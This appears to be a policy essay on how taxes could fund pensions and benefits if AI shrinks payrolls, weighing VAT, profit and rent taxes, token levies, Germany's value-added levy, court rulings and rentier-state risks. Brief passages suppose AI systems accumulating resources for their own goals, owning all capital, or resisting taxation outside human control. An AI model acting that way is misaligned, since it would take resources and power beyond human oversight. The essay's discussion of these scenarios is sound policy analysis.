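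A consumption tax also falls on people who live off their wealth. Korinek and Lockwood show that a permanent consumption tax at rate *c* has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth, both at the rate *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). With a 25 percent consumption tax, for example, someone with savings of 125 can buy goods worth 100, as if the government had taken a fifth of the savings.

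A consumption tax takes the same share whether people spend their money now or in 20 years, so it doesn't discourage saving, unlike a tax on the normal return to capital (the minimum return that makes an investment worthwhile). In one model, a government could replace any tax on the normal return with a higher consumption tax and leave everyone at least as well off. The proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that their relative earning power never changes, but neither assumption holds for real workers, especially those whom AI displaces.

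In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a consumption tax would do no economic harm if labor lost all its value. The government could raise the rate without limit and share out the proceeds until everyone consumed the same amount. They treat this as a direction for policy rather than a literal plan, because at high rates people would evade the tax or do more for themselves at home. At that point, they would add a tax on capital income. They calculate that a flat consumption tax would have to be about 37.5 percent to raise all current American tax revenue.

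In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a published response to an earlier draft of their paper, Weinzierl (2025) agrees that consumption taxes will probably rise but sees this as a smaller change than they do. Most rich countries already have a VAT, and American tax breaks for saving make the income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households. He is more worried about what displaced workers would do. Korinek and Lockwood's model gives everyone the same cash payment, while Weinzierl would consider large subsidies for work, including personally meaningful work that pays little today. Korinek and Lockwood cite research that supports tying aid to work only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as social ties. Work subsidies would also make support depend once again on having a job, which would weaken coverage.

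### Would people without jobs spend too little?

People who lose their wages buy less, but whether a consumption tax would shrink along with payrolls also depends on how much owners of capital spend. Suppose people spend 90 percent of their wages and all other income goes to households. The table shows two possibilities, each with a tax rate that raises 12 at the start.

| | Start | Growth case | Shrinking-payroll case |
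|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption if owners spend half of other income | 74 | 124 | 77.5 |
| Revenue from a 16.2% consumption tax | 12 | 20.1 | 12.6 |
| Consumption if owners spend a fifth of other income | 62 | 82 | 51.3 |
| Revenue from a 19.4% consumption tax | 12 | 15.9 | 9.9 |

In the shrinking-payroll case, consumption falls only if owners spend less than about 43 percent of their additional income. Even if they spend only a fifth, the consumption tax raises more than the 7.5 a payroll charge would. Benefits for people without jobs also support consumption. If the government moved 6.75 from owners who spend a fifth of their income to people who spend all of theirs, consumption would rise by 5.4.

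The objection is stronger when income goes abroad or owners save almost all of it. In theory, saving only delays the tax. Someone who saves 100 at 4 percent has about twice as much after 18 years and pays about twice as much tax when they spend it. But governments must pay pensions every month, and the owner may move abroad before spending the savings.

### If people consume little of what the economy produces

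In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, the delay becomes permanent. This could happen if a few people owned most of the AI industry, already had everything they wanted and reinvested nearly all their profits. It could also happen if AI systems accumulated resources for goals of their own.

Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme case in which an AI entity owns all the capital and people live entirely on tax revenue. A high tax lets people consume more now but slows the growth of the capital they will depend on later. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4 percent a year.

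That is a tax on capital, not on income, so if capital grew by 20 percent a year before tax, a 4 percent tax would take about a quarter of the growth. If people were also less willing to wait for future gains, the best rate would be about 11 percent, which would take almost two thirds of the growth.

Weinzierl doubts that the model describes a workable tax. He thinks that if people still control AI, taxing capital is far less radical than it sounds, since most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and profits. He argues that these taxes help the public see the economic system as legitimate, which may matter more than some lost investment. He also questions whether AI would let people tax it if they didn't control it.

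The second point is serious because the harvesting formula assumes that the tax authority can still collect. The version with a few very rich owners is more relevant to a welfare state. Korinek and Lockwood suggest building on the corporate income tax, but governments would have to change it first, because deductions for depreciation and interest currently exempt much of the normal return.

### Taxing profits without discouraging investment

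Economic rents are returns above what an investor needs to make an investment. Suppose a company can build a data center for 100 and its investors require 8 a year. If it expects to earn 8, a 50 percent profit tax leaves 4, and the company won't build. If it expects to earn 20, the extra 12 is rent. A 50 percent tax on the rent takes 6 and leaves 14, so the company still builds.

A cash-flow tax is designed to collect only the rent. At a 50 percent rate, a company that invests 100 deducts the full amount immediately, which saves it 50 in tax. It can't deduct interest. In effect, the government pays half the cost and receives half the earnings. If the project earns 8, investors receive 4 on their 50, which is still a return of 8 percent.

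This only works if the government pays out when a company has no profits to deduct the cost from, which governments rarely do. During a construction boom, the tax might raise little or lose money for several years. High profits can also be a reward for risk, since the owners of a successful AI company may have backed several others that failed. Korinek and Lockwood see more promise in taxing rents on things nobody can produce more of, such as land, radio spectrum and orbital slots for satellites.

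An ordinary corporate tax falls to some extent on both rents and normal returns. Korinek and Lockwood find that if a government can't separate the two, the best rate is higher when rents make up more of profits. The case for taxing AI companies' profits is therefore strong if the companies have market power and weak if competition forces them to sell at cost.

Capital gains taxes would be useful if AI suddenly raised share prices, because the rise would be a windfall for people who already owned the shares. But the tax is due only when owners sell, and waiting lowers the effective rate. If an investment grows by 5 percent a year and the owner sells after 30 years, a 20 percent tax on the total gain has the same effect as a tax of about 12 percent on each year's gain. In the United States, heirs owe nothing on gains from before they inherited. Taxing gains as they build up would end both advantages,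 although owners of private companies might lack the cash to pay.

### Charges on robots, computing power and AI output

Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing AI that businesses use in production during the first stage. They rely on a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that a government with good enough taxes on consumption and income should not tax the inputs firms buy from one another. For example, a tax on a bakery's software may lead it to choose a more expensive way of making bread, while a tax on bread can raise the same money without affecting how the bakery makes it.

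They do not object to taxing AI services that consumers buy, such as chatbot subscriptions or robot housecleaning. A VAT can already do this. Each firm charges tax on its sales and reclaims the tax on its purchases, so only the final customer bears it.

Korinek and Lockwood's argument against taxing machines is weaker while governments still tax wages heavily and machines lightly, because a tax on machines could then offset an existing bias toward automation. They acknowledge that taxes on robots or computing power can steer companies toward technology that helps workers instead of replacing them, but such steering no longer works once labor has lost most of its value.

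American proposals mostly target the use of AI by both businesses and consumers. Wossnig lists several from 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested a 3 percent levy on revenue from AI models. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10 percent surcharge on what customers pay for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The investor Mark Cuban wanted a fixed charge per token.

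A charge per token is the weakest of these options. Wossnig cites objections by the writer Dave Friedman, who points out that AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens and could reduce the count without changing the service. The price per token has fallen about two-hundredfold a year, so any fixed charge would soon be either far too high or too small to matter. A charge on domestic providers would also favor foreign ones.

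Taxing a percentage of AI revenue avoids the first two problems but raises little at the rates proposed. A 3 percent levy would close the pension gap of 4.5 in the shrinking-payroll case only if AI revenue reached 150, more than the economy's whole output of 125. A 10 percent surcharge would require AI revenue of 45.

ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* argues that these charges would hurt small firms most, because large technology companies can absorb higher costs. ITIF would rather broaden existing taxes, including those on consumption. It therefore agrees with Korinek and Lockwood about business use, though it thinks a collapse in the labor share is unlikely.

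Faivre and Cen (2026) are more favorable in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, partly because they want taxes to pay for AI oversight and discourage harm as well as raise revenue. They note that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. This tax is easy to administer because utilities already measure electricity. But meters can't separate AI from other computing, and companies can move data centers elsewhere. These taxes may be a sensible way to pay for power lines or inspectors, but they are too narrow to pay for pensions.

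### Germany's proposal to charge employers on value added

Germany has debated a broader alternative since the late 1970s, when labor minister Herbert Ehrenberg prompted discussion of a "machine tax", under which employers' social contributions would depend on a firm's value added instead of its wages. *Die Wertschöpfungsabgabe als alternatives Instrument zur Finanzierung der sozialen Sicherung* (Schratzenstaller, Bach and colleagues, 2016) describes the base as wages, profits, interest and rents. A gross version also includes depreciation. Italy's IRAP once had a similar base.

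*Einführung einer Wertschöpfungsabgabe zur Finanzierung der Sozialversicherung* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025) describes two variants of a levy on value added. The levy could replace employers' contributions entirely or supplement them to stabilize revenue. In most proposals, workers' own contributions would still depend on wages.

Suppose employers pay half of the 20 percent charge in the worked cases, which comes to 6 at the start. If a levy of 6 percent of value added replaces the employers' half, the pension fund collects 11.25 in the shrinking-payroll case instead of 7.5, and its gap falls from 4.5 to 0.75. If the government keeps the existing charge and adds a levy, a rate of 3.6 percent of value added closes the 4.5 gap.

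Austrian data give some support for taxing value added instead of wages. Schratzenstaller and colleagues cite a study showing that private-sector value added grew by 23 percent between 2000 and 2005, while wages grew by 16 percent. A levy on value added introduced in 2000 would have raised €900 million more by 2005 than the charges on wages. Replacing all employers' contributions and payroll taxes would have required a rate of 11.6 percent of value added, compared with 29.3 percent of wages.

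The main economic objection is that the levy could reduce investment. Unlike a VAT, which leaves investment untaxed, applies to imports and exempts exports, the levy would tax profits from domestic investment, including investment in exports, while foreign competitors paid nothing. The gross version would also tax depreciation, so it would work like a wealth tax on machinery. Schratzenstaller and colleagues expect some job gains at first, because labor would become cheaper, but think lower investment could later reverse them. Capital-intensive industries would lose most. In the Austrian study, energy companies' payments rose from 6.8 to 11.6 percent of their value added, which cut their operating surplus by about a third.

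*Wertschöpfungsabgabe im Kontext der Sozialversicherungssysteme* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025) found little new research on these effects. The German labor ministry reported no significant new findings since 2017. In one study, Huchzermeier and Rürup were more optimistic and saw a levy on value added as a possible response to large job losses from digital technology. The Swiss government concluded that it didn't need to act and that, if it ever did, it would first use taxes on consumption, wages and capital income.

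Legal scholars once argued that the levy would be a tax with no basis in the constitution, because social contributions must correspond to benefits. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste consider this argument outdated since a 1987 ruling on artists' social insurance, in which the Constitutional Court took a broader view of who may have to contribute. Charging firms without employees probably wouldn't violate equal treatment if lawmakers had good reasons, such as preventing unfair competition. But it is unclear whether the ruling would cover a levy on every industry.

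The levy would probably also weaken the legal protection of pensions. The constitution protects pension claims as property partly because members have paid for them, and courts count the employer's share as part of that payment. A levy on profits would not be tied to individual workers in this way.

### How the bases compare

The table shows what it would take to close the pension gap of 4.5 in the shrinking-payroll case. It assumes that owners spend half their income, that a third of non-wage income is taxable profit, interest or rent, and that AI providers earn an eighth of output, the share Wossnig assumes for AI rents.

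| Base | Size of base | Extra tax rate needed | Ease of avoidance | Effect on investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption, through VAT | 77.5 | 6% | Fairly hard, except by spending abroad | Small |
| Value added of firms | 125 | 4% | Moderate, through payments to foreign affiliates | Negative |
| Profits, interest and rents | 29 | 15% | Easy for multinationals | Negative, unless firms deduct investment at once |
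| Economic rents | Unknown | Unknown | Hard for land, easier for patents and software | None, if measured correctly |
| Capital gains | Depends on sales | Unknown | Easy to delay | Moderate |
| AI providers' income | 15.6 | 29% | Easy if providers are abroad | Discourages businesses from using AI |

VAT does best overall, but it raises less than the table suggests if pensions follow prices. A higher VAT raises prices and therefore pensions, so the government pays part of the revenue back to pensioners. With the higher pension spending included, the VAT rate would have to rise by about 7 percentage points. If pensions followed wages instead, pensioners would bear their full share of the tax. Poorer households spend more of their income, so the tax would also take a larger share of it unless benefits rose to compensate.

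The main drawback of relying on VAT alone is that wealthy owners who save most of their income would pay little tax for years. Combining VAT with taxes on profits and land seems better than using either alone, even if it discourages some investment.

### When the profits go abroad

Most countries would buy much of their AI from foreign companies. Suppose a German retailer replaces €100 million in annual wages with a €70 million annual license fee for American AI software. Its profit rises by €30 million. The government loses €37 million in labor taxes at the average EU rate of 37 percent, and a 20 percent corporate tax on the extra profit recovers only €6 million. The levy on value added would also bring in less, because the license fee, unlike wages, is subtracted from value added as a purchase from another firm.

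Germany could tax consumption where it takes place. If a retailer replaces employees with software and its prices and sales stay the same, its customers pay the same VAT, and nobody has to work out where the software company earned its profit. But the former employees have less money to spend, so VAT revenue would eventually fall unless other people in Germany spent more.

A country could also tax the income at its source. A 10 percent tax on the license fee would raise €7 million, even if the software company reported no profit in Germany. In Wossnig's simulation of a country that imports its AI, a tax on digital revenue or on payments abroad reaches the foreign owner's income, which taxes on corporate profits, robots and computing largely miss. Bastani and colleagues' results also support taxing at the source, since the deficit grows much more when countries tax foreign investors only where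 they live.

Tax treaties often limit such a tax when it is charged on license fees. A tax on revenue also applies to companies that make no profit. The software company may also raise its price, leaving German firms and their customers to pay the tax. This is most likely when competition already keeps prices close to cost.

Germany could also tax its residents' income from foreign shares. This works well only if residents own many of them, as Danish and Norwegian savers do through their funds. In Wossnig's simulation, foreigners gradually acquire about 70 percent of the capital stock in a country that imports AI, and a wealth tax on residents doesn't cover what foreigners own.

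### The global minimum tax and digital taxes in 2026

More than 140 countries agreed on a two-part corporate tax reform coordinated by the OECD. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* explains how it was meant to work. Pillar One would let countries where a multinational has customers tax part of its profits. Pillar Two sets a minimum effective tax rate of 15 percent for companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If one country taxes a subsidiary's profits at a lower rate, others can collect the difference.

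Neither part does much to tax American AI companies. Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of US objections. In January 2026, a deal brokered by the OECD exempted American multinationals from Pillar Two.

Some countries have introduced their own taxes on digital revenue. France introduced a 3 percent tax in 2019 and Britain a 2 percent tax in 2020, but both governments designed them for services such as advertising and online marketplaces, not AI software for businesses. In October 2026, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that the country must tax the "extremely high revenue" from AI and use the money to retrain workers. *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he said later the same day that he wasn't talking about new taxes. He never named a rate or a base. By late November, he saw an AI tax only as a long-term option (*Wildberger bremst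 Debatte um KI-Abgabe*, 2026).

The Windfall Trust wants to revive the global tax agreement and make it progressive, so that the most profitable multinationals pay higher rates than other companies. It suggests raising the minimum rate to perhaps 25 percent and letting customers' countries tax up to half of the profits covered by Pillar One, instead of a quarter.

Suppose an AI company earns €40 billion on revenue of €100 billion, of which €5 billion comes from Germany. Pillar One covers profits above 10 percent of revenue, here €30 billion. A quarter of that is €7.5 billion, and Germany, with 5 percent of the revenue, could tax €375 million of it. At a 20 percent rate it would collect €75 million, or €150 million under the Windfall Trust's proposal. A 3 percent tax on the company's German revenue would also raise €150 million, and Germany could introduce it without a global agreement.

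The higher minimum rate matters more. The Windfall Trust guesses that it could raise at least $400 billion a year worldwide. That seems optimistic while American multinationals are exempt, since they would probably earn much of the profit from AI. The Trust admits that the plan isn't realistic in 2026 but thinks an economic crisis could change governments' minds.

Profit margins are also an imprecise measure of rents. A company with expensive data centers may need a margin well above 10 percent to give investors a normal return, while a software firm with few assets could earn large rents at the same margin. A high tax rate would discourage the first company from investing. Letting companies first deduct a normal return on their capital would address this but reduce revenue.

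## Would voters and courts protect benefits that few people pay for?

A VAT or a tax on profits could make up for the revenue lost as payrolls shrink, but benefits would then depend less clearly on what recipients had paid in. President Franklin Roosevelt told an adviser in 1941 that payroll contributions gave workers a legal, moral and political right to their benefits, and that with those taxes in place "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". If he was right, replacing contributions with other taxes would make pensions easier to cut.

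### What courts protect when money is short

In *Flemming v. Nestor*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1960) rejected the legal part of Roosevelt's claim. The government had deported Ephram Nestor for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s and had stopped his Social Security pension. A lower court found that stopping the pension took away property he had earned, but the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It reasoned that a worker's claim is unlike an annuity holder's because benefits depend on the worker's earnings record, not on the taxes the worker paid. Congress had also reserved the right to change or repeal any part of the program.

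The Court's one limit is that Congress may not cut benefits in a "patently arbitrary" way. Cutting everyone's benefits by the same percentage because the trust fund was empty would almost certainly pass that test. In the shrinking-payroll scenario, retirees would receive 7.5 and have no legal claim to the other 4.5.

German pensioners have more protection. The Federal Constitutional Court (1999) treats pension claims as property because they belong to a particular person, rest on that person's own work and contributions, and secure a livelihood. Benefits that the state grants purely as welfare don't qualify. The court struck down a cap of 2,700 marks a month on some pensions from the former East Germany. But it let parliament abolish generous supplementary schemes, and it allowed cuts to keep the system affordable, provided they were proportionate.

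Pension increases have weaker protection than pensions themselves. A 1983 ruling left open whether the constitution covers yearly adjustments, according to a case report on Lexploria, a legal database. In 2000, parliament replaced the link to wages with a link to inflation, and the Federal Social Court upheld the change two years later, according to HVBG's *Anpassungs der UV-Renten etc. zum 1.7.2000 verfassungsgemäß* (2003). Younger workers have little protection either. In January 2026, the constitutional court declined to hear a complaint from a student who said his contributions would never earn equivalent benefits, according to Verfassungsblog's *Keine intertemporale Freiheitssicherung für den Sozialstaat* (2026).

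Courts can force a government to find money even in a crisis. In 2009, while Latvia relied on emergency loans, it cut old-age pensions by 10 percent, and by 70 percent for pensioners with jobs. Its constitutional court overturned the cuts that December because parliament had not properly considered gentler alternatives, and the state had to repay pensioners. The ruling worked because the crisis was temporary. If a government permanently lost much of its tax base, a court could still order it to pay benefits but could not replace the lost revenue.

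Accounts in members' names give the clearest legal claim, since the money is already there, but governments have still taken such money. Argentina nationalized its private pension accounts in 2008, Hungary took over most of its accounts from 2010, and Poland moved about half of its pension funds' assets to the state in 2014. Singapore's accounts carry a government guarantee, but neither a guarantee nor a property right replaces the contributions someone misses after losing work at 40.

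For people who have never contributed, the best protection may be a right based on need. Germany's constitutional court derives a right to minimum subsistence from human dignity. In April 2026 it confirmed that parliament may vary such benefits only based on actual need, according to ADC Rechtsanwält*innenbüro (2026). The law firm, which represented claimants in the case, was nonetheless dismayed by the ruling. The right to minimum subsistence would survive the end of payroll contributions, but it guarantees much less than an earnings-related pension.

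### Does paying in win political support?

Roosevelt's political claim has held up better than his legal one. Congress ended the federal entitlement to cash welfare for poor families in 1996. In 2025 it made large cuts to other benefits but reduced retirees' taxes on Social Security.

Contributions may not be the main reason some benefits survive. Dynan and colleagues point out that Social Security and Medicare, the health insurance program for older people, mostly serve retirees, whom the public doesn't expect to work. Germany's contributory unemployment insurance was easier to cut. In 2006 the government reduced the maximum period older workers could claim it from 32 months to 18, then partly reversed the cut two years later. New Zealand's pension, which requires no contributions, has kept its link to wages. Serving older people seems to protect a benefit at least as well as requiring contributions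 does, so benefits for younger people who lose their jobs to AI may be easier to cut.

Another explanation is that benefits last when the middle class receives them too. The Swedish sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme made this case in *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998). They compared 11 rich countries using income data from around 1985 and found that those that aimed benefits at the poor reduced inequality less than those that included everyone.

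How much the poor receive depends on the size of the benefits budget as well as their share of it. Suppose one country spends 3 percent of its output on benefits and gives 80 percent of the money to the poorest fifth of the population. Another spends 15 percent and gives every fifth the same amount. The poorest fifth receive 2.4 percent of output in the first country and 3 percent in the second. Korpi and Palme argued that voters approve larger budgets when they expect to benefit themselves.

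Their findings are less encouraging for a flat universal payment. The most successful countries, Sweden, Norway and Finland, combined basic benefits for everyone with earnings-related ones. Where the state paid only a modest flat amount, better-off people bought private insurance and had less reason to support public programs. After a collapse in the labor share, many people would have no earnings to replace, so a government would need some other way to give the middle class a reason to support the system.

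Later research has weakened the paradox without disposing of it:

- Lane Kenworthy (2011) found that the relationship had faded by the 1990s and 2000s.
- Ive Marx, Lina Salanauskaite and Gerlinde Verbist (2013) used more countries and newer data, and found that targeted systems could redistribute a lot if their budgets were large.
- David Brady and Amie Bostic (2015) found less poverty in countries with universal benefits and less support for redistribution in countries that targeted the poor, but no sign that targeting led to smaller budgets.
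- Olivier Jacques and Alain Noël (2018) measured universality by the rules of each program and again found that universal systems redistributed more.

Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Many of these studies classify a system as targeted if most of its money reaches people with low incomes, whatever its rules. A universal pension can look targeted because retirees earn little. If AI put many people out of work, even a basic income paid to everyone might look targeted. The studies that classify countries by their rules are therefore more relevant, and their results mostly favor universal benefits. But none of them can show that universal benefits cause voters to support larger budgets, since countries with strong unions and left-wing parties tend to have both universal benefits and larger budgets.

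### Jobs or checks?

Surveys suggest that people would rather receive support through work. The research firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work and goods were plentiful. Dynan and colleagues report that 67 percent thought a future with few traditional jobs would be mostly bad, because people need work for purpose and dignity, and 21 percent thought it would be mostly good. Asked how people should get an income, 39 percent chose guaranteed public jobs, 31 percent chose a universal monthly payment, 6 percent wanted no general support, and 24 percent weren't sure.

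The commentator Bharat Ramamurti writes in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that middle-aged people were more evenly split on the payment than the young or the old, and that consistent Democratic voters leaned toward it. A plurality of respondents also wanted every citizen to own an equal share of robots and AI systems.

Other surveys that made people choose found the same preference, but by different margins. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) asked what the government should prioritize for workers who lose their jobs to AI. TIME's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people from 60 countries.

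| Survey | Jobs | Payments | Neither, no preference or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramamurti, US | 39% | 31% | 30% |
| Blue Rose Research, US | 54% | 17% | 29% |
| TIME, 60 countries | 52% | 39% | 9% |

Wording probably explains much of the variation. The second survey offered "good-paying jobs", which few people would turn down. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticizes that survey for a different question, which set help for workers against tech companies' profits. The criticism seems fair, but it applies less to the choice between jobs and payments, since both options help workers.

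Many people support both a basic income and a jobs program when they don't have to choose between them. The polling group Data for Progress found that 59 percent of American voters backed a basic income funded by a tax on AI companies, and 74 percent backed a job creation program funded the same way. In Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026), 65 percent favored guaranteed jobs funded by a tax on people earning over $200,000, and 75 percent did when the tax applied only to incomes above $1 million. Support for a basic income also varies by country. In 2019, Gallup found that 43 percent of Americans supported one for workers displaced by AI, compared with 77 percent in Britain and 75 percent in Canada.

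There is less evidence about workers exposed to AI. More in Common's *An Unexpected Solution to AI Economic Uncertainty* reports that Americans who worry most about losing jobs to AI are the most supportive of national service, in which people earn pay and training. Seven times as many Americans preferred national service as preferred direct payments. For earlier automation, Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda found that Europeans in routine jobs supported redistribution more than others did. But in an experiment by Baobao Zhang, telling Americans about the threat of automation barely changed their policy preferences. Fear of job loss may therefore produce less pressure for new benefits than actual job loss would.

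Guaranteed jobs would restore people's sense that they had earned their income, but they wouldn't restore the tax base. In the shrinking-payroll case, workers lose 22.5 in wages. Public jobs at half their former pay would cost 11.25, while benefits at 30 percent of their former pay would cost 6.75. Taxes on other income would have to cover most of the cost of the jobs. The jobs would also have to be useful. Dynan and colleagues suggest care for children and older people, because much of this work requires little equipment or specialized training and many families can't afford to pay for it.

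### A state that doesn't need its workers

So far the threat has come from voters and judges. A more radical argument is that governments themselves would lose interest in people whose work and taxes they no longer needed. It draws on the theory of the rentier state, meaning one that lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the idea to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), as do Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

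1. Governments serve citizens partly because they depend on them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI takes over most work, and its profits replace wages as the main source of tax revenue.
3. A government that depends less on its citizens loses less by neglecting them.
4. AI also weakens citizens' other forms of pressure. Strikes lose their force, and automated police and armies can't refuse orders.
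5. Benefits and political rights therefore erode, even if elections continue.

Some historical evidence suggests that governments are more responsive to citizens when they depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who linked the growth of more inclusive states to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. They add that competition for educated workers gave even autocratic governments a reason to build schools, and that this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies.

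Even if the labor share collapsed, governments would still get much of their revenue from workers. At the average EU tax rates that Bastani and colleagues use, labor supplies about three quarters of the revenue from taxes on labor and capital income when the labor share is 60 percent, and about 45 percent when it is 30 percent. In either case, a government would need its workers less than today, but it could not ignore them. It could do so only if automation were nearly complete.

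Even then, neglect might not follow. Democracies already spend heavily on retirees, who do little paid work, partly because retirees vote. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that votes are effective only because governments also depend on people in other ways. If so, elections could continue while officials relied on AI to draft and carry out laws that few citizens understood. Past cases can't settle this, because every democracy so far has needed human workers, soldiers and officials.

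### Norway, the Gulf monarchies and Alaska

Norway is the usual counterexample. It had been a democracy with strong unions for decades before it found oil in 1969, and it used the revenue to support its welfare state. But the oil fund pays for only about a quarter of government spending, so Norway still depends on its workers. Its experience shows that established institutions can manage a windfall, but not that they could survive without taxpayers.

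The Gulf monarchies fit the theory more closely, since they have long drawn most of their revenue from oil and gas and given citizens little say in choosing their rulers. But they have not left citizens destitute. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI tokens, claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to reconcile with the free health care, subsidies and public jobs that both states have provided.

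Gulf citizens' benefits are not secure. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the region, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new spending. In 2020, after oil prices fell, his government tripled VAT to 15 percent and ended a monthly allowance for state employees, without needing the approval of an elected parliament. This fits the view that rulers pay to prevent unrest, and it makes the claim about automated police more worrying. The region's foreign workers do most of the private-sector work but receive few of the benefits, so a government's need for people's labor doesn't guarantee them good treatment either.

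Alaska shows how a democracy can treat payments that recipients don't fund. The state has had no personal income tax since 1980, and almost every resident qualifies for a yearly dividend from its Permanent Fund. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. Yet after oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, reducing it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that dividends, like other spending, need the legislature's approval each year.

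The formula for larger dividends is still in state law, but lawmakers have generally ignored it since. In 2018 voters elected Mike Dunleavy as governor after he promised to restore full payments. His budget for 2025 proposed about $3,900 per person, and the legislature approved $1,000. The state constitution bars lawmakers from spending the fund's principal, but it doesn't protect the dividend.

Alaska has kept its shares but reduced what residents receive from them, which counts against the idea that a payment is safe once everyone receives it. It also qualifies a point that Dynan and colleagues raise in favor of public ownership, that governments would find it harder to give up shares than to change tax rates. Alaska's lawmakers used the money for public services and avoided an income tax, which many voters also wanted, so they weren't neglecting people they no longer needed. The poorest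 residents lost most relative to their incomes, because a cut of $1,000 per person takes the same amount from everyone.

### How far the oil comparison goes

Researchers also dispute whether oil makes governments less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally lead to authoritarian rule. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on how much of the income reaches the government directly.

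That would make a large public wealth fund riskier than it looks, because the fund would give the government money that doesn't depend on taxpayers' cooperation. Drago and Laine want to strengthen democratic institutions and spread AI in ways that keep ordinary people economically useful. *Position* instead urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. An early tax would secure revenue, but it would not require later governments to spend it on benefits.

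Oil stays in the ground, but AI companies can move their profits and some of their data centers abroad, which could hurt welfare states sooner. A government that relied on these companies for revenue might cut benefits to keep their taxes low, even if its citizens had lost none of their political rights.
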